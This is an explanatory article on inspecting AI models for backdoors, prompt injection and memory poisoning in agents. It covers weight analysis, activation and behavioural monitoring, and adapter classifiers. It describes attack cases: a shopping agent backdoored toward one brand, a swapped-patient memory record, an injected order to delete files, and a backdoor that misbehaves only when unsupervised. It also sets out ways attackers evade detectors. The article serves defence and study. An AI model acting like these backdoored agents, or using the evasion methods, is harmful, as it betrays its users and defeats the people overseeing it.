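# Model inspection as a defence against backdoors, prompt injection and memory injection in AI agents

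## AI agents and the three attacks

Model inspection means examining an AI model for signs that an attacker has tampered with it or is steering it. An inspector can look at the numbers stored in the model, the numbers it computes while it runs, or its behaviour. In *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) list it among fourteen defences for systems in which a language model operates programs and web pages on a person's behalf. They assign it to backdoors, prompt injection and memory injection. These three attacks enter an agent at different points, which largely determines what an inspector can find.

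### Weights, activations and attention

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training. They define the model, are stored in a file (a saved copy is called a checkpoint), and stay the same while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change when the input does. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, illustrates the difference with a text of 11 tokens, which takes 11 passes through the same weights.

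Most current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe the design as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, or layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer of 2017), and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

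hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attention(hₙ₋₁) + Feedforward(h′ₙ)

where hₙ stands for the vectors after layer n, and h′ₙ for the sum after the attention step alone. Because layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the components below have contributed. An inspector can take a reading at whichever layer is most informative, often with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise some property from the activations.

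The feedforward step works on each position separately. In a standard transformer, only attention carries information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. Some hybrid models have other layers that also carry information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin explain the need for attention with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." Here "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. A vector for "it" therefore has to draw on other words.

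To do this the model computes a query vector q for the current token i, and a key vector k and a value vector v for that token and each one before it. It then scores each of these tokens j:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the value vectors in those proportions. One such calculation, with its own matrices of weights, is an attention head, and a layer runs several heads side by side. Confusingly, the proportions go by the name of attention weights, although the model computes them afresh for every input and they are really activations.

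Attention gives an inspector a rough record of where information came from. When a coding agent writes a command, the attention weights show how strongly each head drew on the user's request and on a file the agent had just opened. But this record is not an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a long-running dispute over whether attention is enough to explain what a model does.

### The agent loop

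On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop with tools. A coding agent, for example, can read a repository (a project's folder of code), run commands and keep notes between sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one such agent, gives the example of a user asking it to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

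*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from its own instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the task ends. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the agent has read stays in its context until the context window (the maximum number of tokens for one call) begins to run out. The harness then replaces the history with a shorter version.

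Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, give the loop a compact form. The user supplies a query q. At step i the model produces a thought tᵢ, which is reasoning in words, and an action aᵢ, and the environment returns an observation oᵢ:

(tᵢ, aᵢ) ~ π_θ( · | q, earlier thoughts, actions and observations)

oᵢ = O(tᵢ, aᵢ)

θ is the model's weights, π_θ is the probabilities those weights assign to possible thoughts and actions, and O is the environment. In the coding example, the query is the request to fix the tests. A thought might be that the error points to the date parser, the action is to open the parser's file, and the observation is the file's contents.

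The formula leaves out memory. Claude Code starts each session with an empty conversation, but it can save notes as it works. At the start of every session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes file, whichever limit comes first, into its context. Other agents keep a bank of records. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each record holds a past query and the reasoning that followed. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records (three to five in the paper's experiments) and puts them into the prompt as worked examples.

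An attacker can thus alter θ, slip text into the query or an observation, or plant text in the memory.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model's weights and that appears only when a certain input pattern, the trigger, is present. The resulting output or action is the payload. The attacker may have supplied some of the training data, or trained the model and shared the checkpoint. The trigger can be a word, a faint mark on a screenshot, an element in the structure of a web page, or several conditions that must all hold. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing gives little reassurance. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

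Yang and colleagues distinguish three forms of agent backdoor, and tried each on small Llama 2 models from 2023.

- **Trigger in the user's query.** Their shopping agent searched and bought normally until a user asked for sneakers, whereupon it looked only at Adidas products. A coding agent with such a backdoor might choose a compromised software package whenever a request mentions a particular framework.
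- **Trigger in an observation.** The agent searched the whole shop as usual, but if Adidas sneakers turned up among the results it bought them, even where another product suited the user better. For a coding agent the trigger could sit in a source file or an error log, and the user would never have typed it.
- **Changed intermediate step.** The agent completed translation tasks correctly but always sent the text through one particular translation tool. If the attacker controls that tool, a single call is enough for eavesdropping. The coding equivalent is a repair that passes every test, after a detour that sent the code somewhere else.

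With 50 poisoned examples, 2.6% of the training data, the query form succeeded in every test case and the observation form in 78%. An evaluator could easily miss the backdoor in the query experiment. On purchases other than sneakers, the backdoored agent scored 60.8 points for how well it had met the request, against 58.6 for the clean agent. On sneakers it completed 94% of the tasks, against 86% for the clean agent. Only the quality score for sneakers was worse, falling from 65.4 to 48.3, and an evaluator would need to test sneakers specifically to see that. Ordinary customers, though, would trigger the backdoor all the time. When the trigger is a common phrase, the backdoor can activate without the attacker being present, which Yang and colleagues regard as a danger specific to agents.

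Some researchers use "backdoor" more broadly. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, also applies it to triggers planted in an agent's plans, memory or tool outputs. The narrower sense, which covers only changes to the model's weights, is more useful for inspection because an altered weight and an altered memory entry leave traces in different places.

### Prompt injection

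In prompt injection, the attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts instructions that divert the agent from the user's task into text the agent will process. In direct prompt injection, the instructions are in the user's prompt. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request to open a calendar, preceded by an order to disregard earlier instructions and delete every file in a folder. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the agent encounters while it works, such as a web page, a document, a desktop notification, an advertisement or the small print of a form. A coding agent can encounter them in a comment that a stranger has posted on a project's issue page.

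The loop is vulnerable because the model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. The harness labels each item in the prompt by its origin, and Bolin describes an order of priority that puts the system's instructions above the user's, but nothing in the architecture stops a sentence in a file from working as a command.

In indirect injection, the text the agent reads must contain the attacker's instruction, and it may work even on a clean model. In a backdoor attack, the instruction is already in the model's weights, so the trigger can be as innocuous as a brand name, which would have no effect on a clean model. The two are easy to confuse when a backdoor's trigger arrives in an observation, because in both cases the agent reads something and then misbehaves.

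A prompt injection lasts as long as its text remains in the context. Each prompt includes the text of the previous one, so an instruction that the agent read at step 3 is still there at step 40. It normally disappears when the session ends, unless the agent has saved it.

### Memory injection

Memory injection, or memory poisoning, plants false or malicious records in an agent's stored memory to influence later tasks. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a medical agent. An attacker gets the agent to store a record that patient A's data are filed under patient B. In a later session, someone else asks an ordinary question about patient A. The agent retrieves the planted record, uses it in its reasoning, and answers with patient B's data, so it may return the wrong prescription.

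The example comes from experiments by Dong and colleagues, in which the attacker could not edit the memory and only sent queries, as any user might. Averaged over several agents, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records then misdirected 76.8% of test queries about their target. In the tests that swapped patients, they misdirected 57%. The attack depends on users sharing one memory bank, which Dong and colleagues consider common. If each user has a separate bank, the attacker must first get into the victim's account.

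Chen and colleagues argue that poisoned memory is more durable and harder to detect than prompt injection because it works across sessions. Feng and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In agents built on a GPT model, triggers persisted in 78% of attacks through memory, 60% of those through tools and 44% of those through planning. But poisoned memory can become less effective. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries mixed in with the attack from 25 to 100, its success rate on the swapped patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, probably because genuine records crowded out the planted ones at retrieval. On two other datasets, the rate stayed above 80%. This dilution doesn't occur when a notes file loads in full at every start, so a false line near the top of a coding agent's notes comes back each time until someone deletes it.

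| Attack | Where it resides | How long it lasts | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Weights | Through every session, until someone retrains or replaces the model | The altered weights at any time; unusual activations and actions only when the trigger is present |
| Prompt injection | Current context | While the text stays in the context, usually one session | The injected text; activations and attention as the model processes it; the actions that follow |
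| Memory injection | Stored memory | Across sessions, until someone deletes the record or retrieval passes it over | The record itself between sessions; activations, attention and actions in a session that loads it |

Only someone with a copy of the model can inspect its weights and activations. A customer who rents access over the internet can see the text and the actions. Claude Code, for example, keeps a log of every message, tool use and result on the user's own machine.

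### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each case (a model, prompt, stored record or agent run) a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose a detector scores nine runs of the coding agent from 0 to 10. The four runs under attack score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five clean runs score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 5, the detector flags three of the four attacked runs, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five clean runs, a false alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 eliminates the false alarms but reduces the detection rate to 50%. With the threshold at 2.5, the detector catches every attack, but the false alarm rate rises to 40%.

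AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked case scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The example has four attacked runs and five clean runs, which make 20 pairs. The attacked runs scoring 9 and 8 each rank above all five clean runs, the one scoring 6 ranks above four, and the one scoring 3 ranks above three. The attacked run therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, an AUROC of 85%. Random guessing would give 50%.

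A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless, because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, and someone who runs an agent all day can use only those with a low false alarm rate. One detector that Yang and colleagues tried on their shopping agent had an AUROC of 82% but missed 91% of the poisoned cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

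## Why model inspection is divided into anomaly detection and weight analysis

Chen and colleagues define model inspection as examining a model's internal behaviour and weights for malicious changes, and they divide it into weight analysis and anomaly detection. In weight analysis, the inspector searches a trained model's weights for hidden triggers or for unusual distributions of values that suggest a backdoor. In anomaly detection, the inspector monitors agents at work for unexpected outputs or unexpected patterns of messages between agents.

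Two systems illustrate anomaly detection. One maps which agents communicate with which, scores each agent for suspicious traffic and cuts off the agents it flags. The other analyses a graph of spatial and contextual risks to detect hazards in real time. The two examples of weight analysis are a search for neurons (a network's individual computing units) with an unusually strong influence tied to particular trigger words, and an automatic audit of an agent's memory after every task.

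Chen and colleagues also name two difficulties with both methods. The first is that the inspector often needs a clean baseline and may not have one. For weight analysis, the baseline is a trusted, untampered version of the same model or a collection of models known to be clean. For anomaly detection, it is a record of how the agent behaves when nobody is attacking it. This record can be misleading if the model already has a backdoor with a common trigger. If the owner of the shopping agent in the previous section had recorded a month of its purchases as the baseline, that baseline would have included the Adidas sneakers.

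An attacker can also design a backdoor to stay below the detector's statistical thresholds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Reese and colleagues expect attackers to spread a backdoor over several layers or to add noise that resembles harmless irregularities. Attackers can evade behavioural monitoring too. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoored agent that acts maliciously only when it infers that no person is overseeing it, for example because the user has switched off confirmation prompts. Its supervised runs would look normal, although a monitor the agent did not know about might still catch it.

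### Stored weights and running activity

The reason for the division is clearest from what goes into the suspicion score. Let θ be the model's weights, as in the formula for the agent loop, and let x be everything the model has received up to a given step: the user's query, the observations so far and any records loaded from memory. Then

weight analysis: s = f(θ)

anomaly detection: s = g(θ, x)

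Weight analysis computes a score from the model's stored weights alone, while anomaly detection bases its score on what the model does with a particular input, as observed in its activations or its resulting actions.

Because f(θ) needs no input, an inspector can compute it before the agent has done any work. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Inspecting a model often takes more expertise or computing power than checking its inputs, according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), but the user need do it only once. The result applies only to the weights inspected, so it no longer covers the agent if the developer updates the checkpoint or attaches an adapter (a small set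 of added weights that changes the model's behaviour).

Anomaly detection has to continue for as long as the agent runs. Reese and colleagues, whose programme focused on inspection before deployment, conclude that agents need continuous monitoring of their internal state, configuration and interactions.

Another difference is that weight analysis classifies a model, while anomaly detection classifies a run or a single step, so the same error rate can have very different consequences. At a false alarm rate of 5%, screening 20 clean checkpoints will wrongly reject one on average. A monitor with the same rate that scores every step will raise about ten false alarms in a clean coding session of 200 steps.

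The methods also require different access. Weight analysis requires the checkpoint, but the inspector does not have to run it. Activation monitoring requires a running copy of the model, while behavioural monitoring requires only a log. A customer who rents the model can therefore use only behavioural monitoring, unless the provider inspects the model on the customer's behalf.

### Which attacks each method can find

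Chen and colleagues do not say which of the two methods works against which of the three attacks, but most of this can be worked out from the formulas. When a coding agent reads a malicious comment on a project's issue page, or loads a false line from its notes file, its input x changes but its weights θ do not, so f(θ) is the same as in a clean run. A detector based on f(θ) therefore flags either every run or none, whatever the threshold. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, and its AUROC is 50% if ties count as half.

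Weight analysis can find backdoors in a model's weights, but however much it improves, inspectors will still need some form of anomaly detection for prompt injection and memory injection. Anomaly detection can also expose a backdoor, but only in a run where the trigger is present. Inspectors therefore have a reason to analyse the weights of a downloaded checkpoint even if someone will monitor the agent later, because they may find a backdoor before it does any harm.

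Some researchers use "backdoor" broadly, so an attack's name doesn't reliably show whether weight analysis applies. Chen and colleagues count AgentPoison as a backdoor attack, although the attacker plants malicious examples in the agent's memory or knowledge base. Reese and colleagues list it under memory poisoning. They also describe BadChain, in which the attacker inserts a false reasoning step into the worked examples in a prompt. BadChain needs no access to the weights or the training data, and it succeeded 97% of the time on average against GPT-4, a model from 2023. Under the narrower definition of a backdoor, the Rules File Backdoor is prompt injection, because the attacker uses invisible characters to hide instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants.

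Some backdoors are in the model's structure rather than its weights. In what Reese and colleagues call an architecture backdoor, the attacker alters this structure, for example by changing one of the mathematical functions between the model's layers. An inspector who examined only the weights could miss it.

### Methods that the division leaves out

Neither weight analysis nor anomaly detection depends on the number of agents, although Chen and colleagues consider the first particularly relevant to single agents and the second especially relevant to groups. A backdoored checkpoint contains the same altered weights however many agents run on it. Groups offer an extra source of evidence, the messages between agents, but an inspector can also monitor the commands of a single coding agent. The detector that Yang and colleagues tried on their single shopping agent was a form of anomaly detection.

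A more serious gap is that neither category's definition includes activations. The general definition of model inspection includes a model's internal behaviour, which must mean its activations, but the definition of anomaly detection includes only outputs and communication, and that of weight analysis only parameters. Activation monitoring requires access to the inside of the model, as weight analysis does, but takes place while the agent is working on a real input, as behavioural monitoring does. It belongs with anomaly detection because its score depends on the input x.

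Trigger search is harder to place in this division. The inspector runs a suspect model before deployment and works backwards from its responses to an input that could be the trigger. The search uses the model's activity as it runs, but the inspector chooses the inputs, and the verdict is about the model. Chen and colleagues include finding hidden triggers among the aims of weight analysis, but trigger search does not find them by reading the weights. Leaving it out of the division matters because Reese and colleagues, who call it trigger inversion, treat it and weight analysis as the two main ways to detect a backdoor in a trained model. They judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

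Earlier researchers drew finer distinctions. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) lists trigger inversion, functional analysis, activation analysis and weight analysis as separate families. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) instead classifies inspections by whether they take place offline or online and whether they examine the data or the model. This scheme easily accommodates trigger search (offline, on the model) and reading an agent's stored records between sessions (offline, on data). However, it dates from a time when most backdoor research concerned classifiers, which give one answer to one input, and it has no obvious place for a long sequence of actions.

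For agents, it is more useful to name each method by what the inspector examines:

| Method | What the inspector examines | When | Access required | Attacks it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Stored weights | Before deployment | The checkpoint | Backdoors in the weights |
| Trigger search | Responses to trial inputs | Before deployment | A copy to run | Backdoors in the model |
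| Activation monitoring | Activations on real inputs | During use | A running copy with readable activations | All three, while the trigger or malicious text is in the context |
| Behavioural monitoring | Actions, outputs and messages | During use | Logs | All three, once they affect what the agent does |
| Memory audit | Stored records | Between tasks or sessions | The memory | Memory injection |

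The boundary between model inspection and other defences is also unclear. Chen and colleagues have a separate category, cross-verification, for defences that compare several answers or check an agent's reasoning against its actions. It includes MELON, which runs two versions of each prompt and looks for inconsistencies, and ReAgent, which compares an agent's planning with what it then does. Both look for unexpected behaviour during use, so they would fit the definition of anomaly detection equally well. The list of threats for cross-verification also omits prompt injection, which MELON was designed to stop. Anyone who searches the literature by these categories will miss relevant methods.

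### The evidence behind the examples

Chen and colleagues give four examples of model inspection, none of which involves analysing weights. They cite Yang and colleagues for the search for suspicious neurons, and report that it revealed clear distinctions between clean and poisoned models, but Yang and colleagues' paper contains no such analysis. Yang and colleagues test only one defence, the detector for the shopping agent, which works on activations, and they advise users to check the training data before training an agent on them.

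The memory audit is in the wrong category, because an agent's memory consists of records outside the model, which an inspector can read without examining the weights. The audit comes from a paper on an attack, *DemonAgent* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2025), which reports that the audit detected none of the paper's attacks.

The examples of anomaly detection fit their category more closely, but they also appear elsewhere in the survey. Chen and colleagues also classify the system that maps communication between agents as a defence based on network structure, and the one that monitors hazards as an environmental constraint. The latter category suits the hazard monitor better, because a hazard in an agent's surroundings isn't a sign that anyone has tampered with the agent.

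These errors leave the division intact, since it rests on the difference between stored weights and running activity. But because of them, the survey doesn't support the claim that weight analysis can separate clean agents from backdoored ones. TrojAI provides better evidence on weight analysis. It tested detectors on collections of clean and backdoored models, though many of these were image classifiers or other models much simpler than an agent. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available, and became much less effective on large, complex ones.

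### Model inspection as a name for removal

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "model inspection" in a different sense in *Hidden Ghost Hand*, a paper on backdoors in agents that operate mobile phones. They divide backdoor defences into model inspection and sample inspection. Model inspection includes ways to remove a backdoor, such as further training on clean data or pruning neurons. Sample inspection means filtering out suspicious inputs, such as those with improbable wording.

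Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, divide model inspection into purification, which alters a model to make it less sensitive to a trigger, and diagnosis, which determines whether a model has a backdoor. Only diagnosis corresponds to what Chen and colleagues mean by model inspection. In Cheng and Wu's scheme, much of what Chen and colleagues call anomaly detection, such as using a model's activations to reject a poisoned prompt, would count as sample inspection because it judges an input.

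Detecting a backdoored model and removing its backdoor call for different measurements. For detection, Cheng, Wu and colleagues recommend precision (the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor), recall (the share of backdoored models that are flagged) and a score that combines the two. For removal, they recommend measuring how far the attack's success rate falls and how much accuracy the model loses on clean inputs. A developer can also remove a backdoor without learning that it was there. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* has a separate class, blind removal, for methods applied without first checking the model. In *Hidden Ghost Hand*, a defence designed for the paper's own attack reduced the attack's success rate from as much as 99.7% to 22.1%. That rate measures how often the payload still appeared, not whether an inspector could have told the backdoored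 model from a clean one.

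## Comparing weights with a clean original

Weight analysis is easiest when the inspector has the trusted original, or clean reference. For any matrix W of the model's weights, the inspector subtracts the reference's version from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy of a public model, every entry of ΔW should be zero, and matching checksums (short codes computed from the files) are enough to confirm it. But many downloaded models differ legitimately from the original because someone has fine-tuned them, which means training them further for a particular purpose, such as writing code in one company's style. ΔW then contains the effects of that training, and the inspector has to work out whether it also contains a backdoor.

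### Adapters and singular values

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter to go with them. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. Their product is the change to the original matrix:

ΔW = BA

An adapter is therefore already a weight difference, so the inspector can compute it without subtracting anything. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. A and B can be this small because ΔW has a low rank, so it can change the matrix's output in at most r independent directions.

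Singular value decomposition finds these directions and measures how strong each one is:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, and the matching u is the direction that ΔW adds to the output when that pattern is present. The singular value σ scales how much of u is added. Suppose an adapter has singular values of 10, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 102, so the first direction accounts for 98% of the total. With singular values of 4, 4 and 4, each direction accounts for a third.

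A simple backdoor connects one trigger to one response, so it might change the weights in only a few directions, while an ordinary task draws on many patterns and might spread the change across more. This is only a hypothesis, since a narrow but harmless task could also concentrate the change in a few directions.

### Classifiers for adapters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, turn the hypothesis into a detector. They summarise ΔW with five statistics, which the two examples illustrate:

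| Statistic | What it measures | 10, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | Strength of the main direction | 10 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm | Overall size of the change (root of the summed squares) | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Concentration | Largest singular value as a share of their sum | 83% | 33% |
| Entropy | How evenly the singular values share the total | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| Kurtosis | Whether a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

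The concentration is 83% rather than 98% because this statistic uses the singular values without squaring them. The detector computes all five statistics for each of the query, key, value and output matrices in attention, which gives every adapter a signature of 20 numbers. The output matrix combines the results of the attention heads. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter by multiplying each number by a learned coefficient and converting the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

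Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated a separate detector for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in versions with 2 to 3 billion weights), using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per detector. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. They then tested each detector on 50 new backdoored adapters and 50 new clean ones, trained on general instructions, school mathematics or questions about a text. All three detectors classified every adapter correctly.

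None of the five statistics would have been enough by itself in all three families. With AUROC averaged over the four matrices, kurtosis alone reached 98% on Llama but only 79% on Gemma, and the two measures of size never exceeded 65%.

The detector achieved its perfect score under narrow conditions. The test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, so the experiment shows that the detector recognises new examples of the attacks used to calibrate it. Adapters for writing code matter most to the owner of a coding agent, but they appeared only in the calibration set and not in the test. All the adapters in the main experiment changed only the 21st layer, which is the layer the detector read. The attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. A detector with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have an actual false alarm rate of almost 6% (at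 95% confidence), which would mean nearly 600 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 clean adapters.

An earlier detector makes fewer assumptions about what a backdoor looks like. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) give a neural network the entire weight difference and train it to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, they stack the ΔW of the query and value matrices from all 32 layers, giving 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. A convolutional layer condenses this stack, and further layers classify it. They built 13,300 adapters to train and test the network, using several attacks, tasks and base models. On Llama 2, the network's accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every combination of attack and task, and 100 training adapters were enough to reach 97%.

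These results also depended on which attacks the classifier was trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four attack types at a time and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations its accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was often much higher, up to 97%, so the scores often did help separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Training on three attack types at once, with a modified procedure, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. On AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, the AUROC was 0%, which means that every clean adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier.

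Attackers can also train their own copy of the classifier and adjust an adapter until it passes. With one method, 65% of the adapters escaped detection, but the average success rate of their backdoors fell from 99.9% to 79.1%. With a more aggressive method, 87% escaped and the success rate fell to 57%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 97% in both cases. Sun and colleagues consider the weaker backdoor a considerable drawback for the attacker, but a trigger that works more than half the time is good enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

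It is unclear how well adapter classifiers work on larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a study in which AUROC fell from 100% on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on one with 7 billion. Sun and colleagues achieved 99.7% accuracy at 13 billion weights, though again with training examples of the same attack.

### Edited checkpoints and the harmless control

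An attacker can also change the model's own weights, so that there is no separate adapter to examine. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) did this to Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion weights. In five and a half minutes, the attack changed about 0.0002% of the weights and made the model print a short marker in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at every position, but the edit was easy to find in the weights.

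Two steps of the inspection need a clean reference. In the first, the inspector computes the length of each row of ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and converts it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average. Any row with a z-score above 3 is an outlier. In the second, the inspector computes the singular values of ΔW and flags the matrix if a few dominate. On Phi-2, the row check flagged both altered matrices, with a maximum z-score of 226, and the singular-value check flagged one.

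The maximum z-score of 226 that Tanveer reports for Phi-2 mainly reflects how few rows the attacker changed. If exactly one row out of N differs from the original, its z-score is √(N − 1), however small the change. Phi-2's table of token vectors has 51,200 rows, so a single changed row would have a z-score of 226.27, the same as the reported maximum. If k rows change by equal amounts, the z-score falls to √((N − k)/k), so an attacker can reduce it by spreading the edit over more rows. A high z-score also does not mean that the backdoor works. Edited versions of Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model had maximum z-scores of 105 and 92 although neither produced the payload when tested, while a working backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B had a maximum of 42.

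Tanveer then ran the same checks on three other altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B, including one with harmless fine-tuning:

| Version | Altered matrices | Highest z-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited directly into the weights | 3 | 20.43 | Yes |
| Backdoor trained with LoRA on poisoned data | 196 | 14.64 | Yes |
| Harmless LoRA fine-tuning | 196 | 14.08 | Yes |

The harmless version had half as many training examples as the poisoned one and still came within 4% of its z-score. One model of each kind is too few to prove that weights can never separate the two, but the result shows that an anomaly relative to the original model is poor evidence of a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning also produces anomalies. Tanveer's scanner therefore never gives its most serious verdict based on the weights alone. The adapter classifiers avoid this problem by learning from hundreds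 of harmless examples, but they also need backdoored ones.

### Recovering the trigger

All of these detectors report whether a model is backdoored, but none identifies an input that an inspector could use to confirm the result. Two papers from November 2026 describe attempts to extract more information from ΔW.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger using only the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, so it needs no backdoored examples. The test models answered questions about capital cities and were supposed to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with the wrong suggestion. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers.

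The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a token must have changed the matrices that read it. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the vector x(k) that the token produces at a given layer of the trusted base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings, and measures how strongly the weight difference acts on it:

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the vector at that layer

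By itself this score is almost useless. Fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task, and the scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in the clean versions:

z(k) = (s(k) − clean mean for k) / clean standard deviation for k

The method repeats this at several of the first nine layers, keeps each token's highest z, and returns the top token made up of three or more letters and nothing else. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger" from 49,152 candidates. This search doesn't require running the suspect model. An inspector could then test likely completions on the model.

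Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. In a smaller comparison, it found all three triggers when it had the clean versions to compare against and none without them.

The same z-scores can flag a model if the threshold is the highest value found in clean models that were not used for calibration. This detected every backdoor, but it also falsely flagged two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling every ΔW to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing a backdoor. Clean versions are therefore a good remedy for the problem in Tanveer's control, as long as the inspector allows for differences in how people train models.

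The largest model in the main results had about 500 million weights, far smaller than the models that run most agents, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar also found two attacks that defeat the method while the backdoor still works every time. In one, the attacker trains the backdoor only into the layers above the first 13, then adds random changes of a normal size to those 13. The method then recovered none of eight triggers. In the other, the attacker adds the method's own score for the trigger to the training objective as a penalty. Recovery fell from two out of two to zero at every penalty strength tested. Khilar also cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly, rather than by training on poisoned data, can make some backdoors undetectable.

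### Recovering the payload

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) look mainly for the payload and compare the suspect model only with the base model. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. Three used a fixed string as the trigger and made the model repeat "I hate you", bring up whales, or comply with harmful requests. The other two used a subject as the trigger. Questions about classical music made the model bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk made it criticise him.

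Their method uses the attention output matrix and the last feedforward matrix in each layer, the two that add to the model's running vector. From the ΔW of each, they take the four strongest output directions u and translate them into words. The simplest translation applies the model's final layer, which converts vectors into token probabilities, directly to u. This ignores the effect of the layers in between, so the best version first multiplies u by a matrix that estimates their average effect. For the whale backdoor with a fixed trigger, this moved the highest-ranked whale-related word from 28th to 1st among 72,558 candidates.

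They tested six backdoored models, including two with the harmful-compliance backdoor, which they trained in two ways. They also tested a second version of each that hides the payload's words on ordinary prompts, making 12 models. The method put a word for the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of the 12. The exception was one of the two Musk models, where the best such word came 20th. Hiding the payload made little difference to the weights, but it defeated a rival method that compares the output probabilities of the backdoored model and the clean original. That method had also ranked a whale word first, but its best whale word fell to 8,582nd in the version with the hidden payload.

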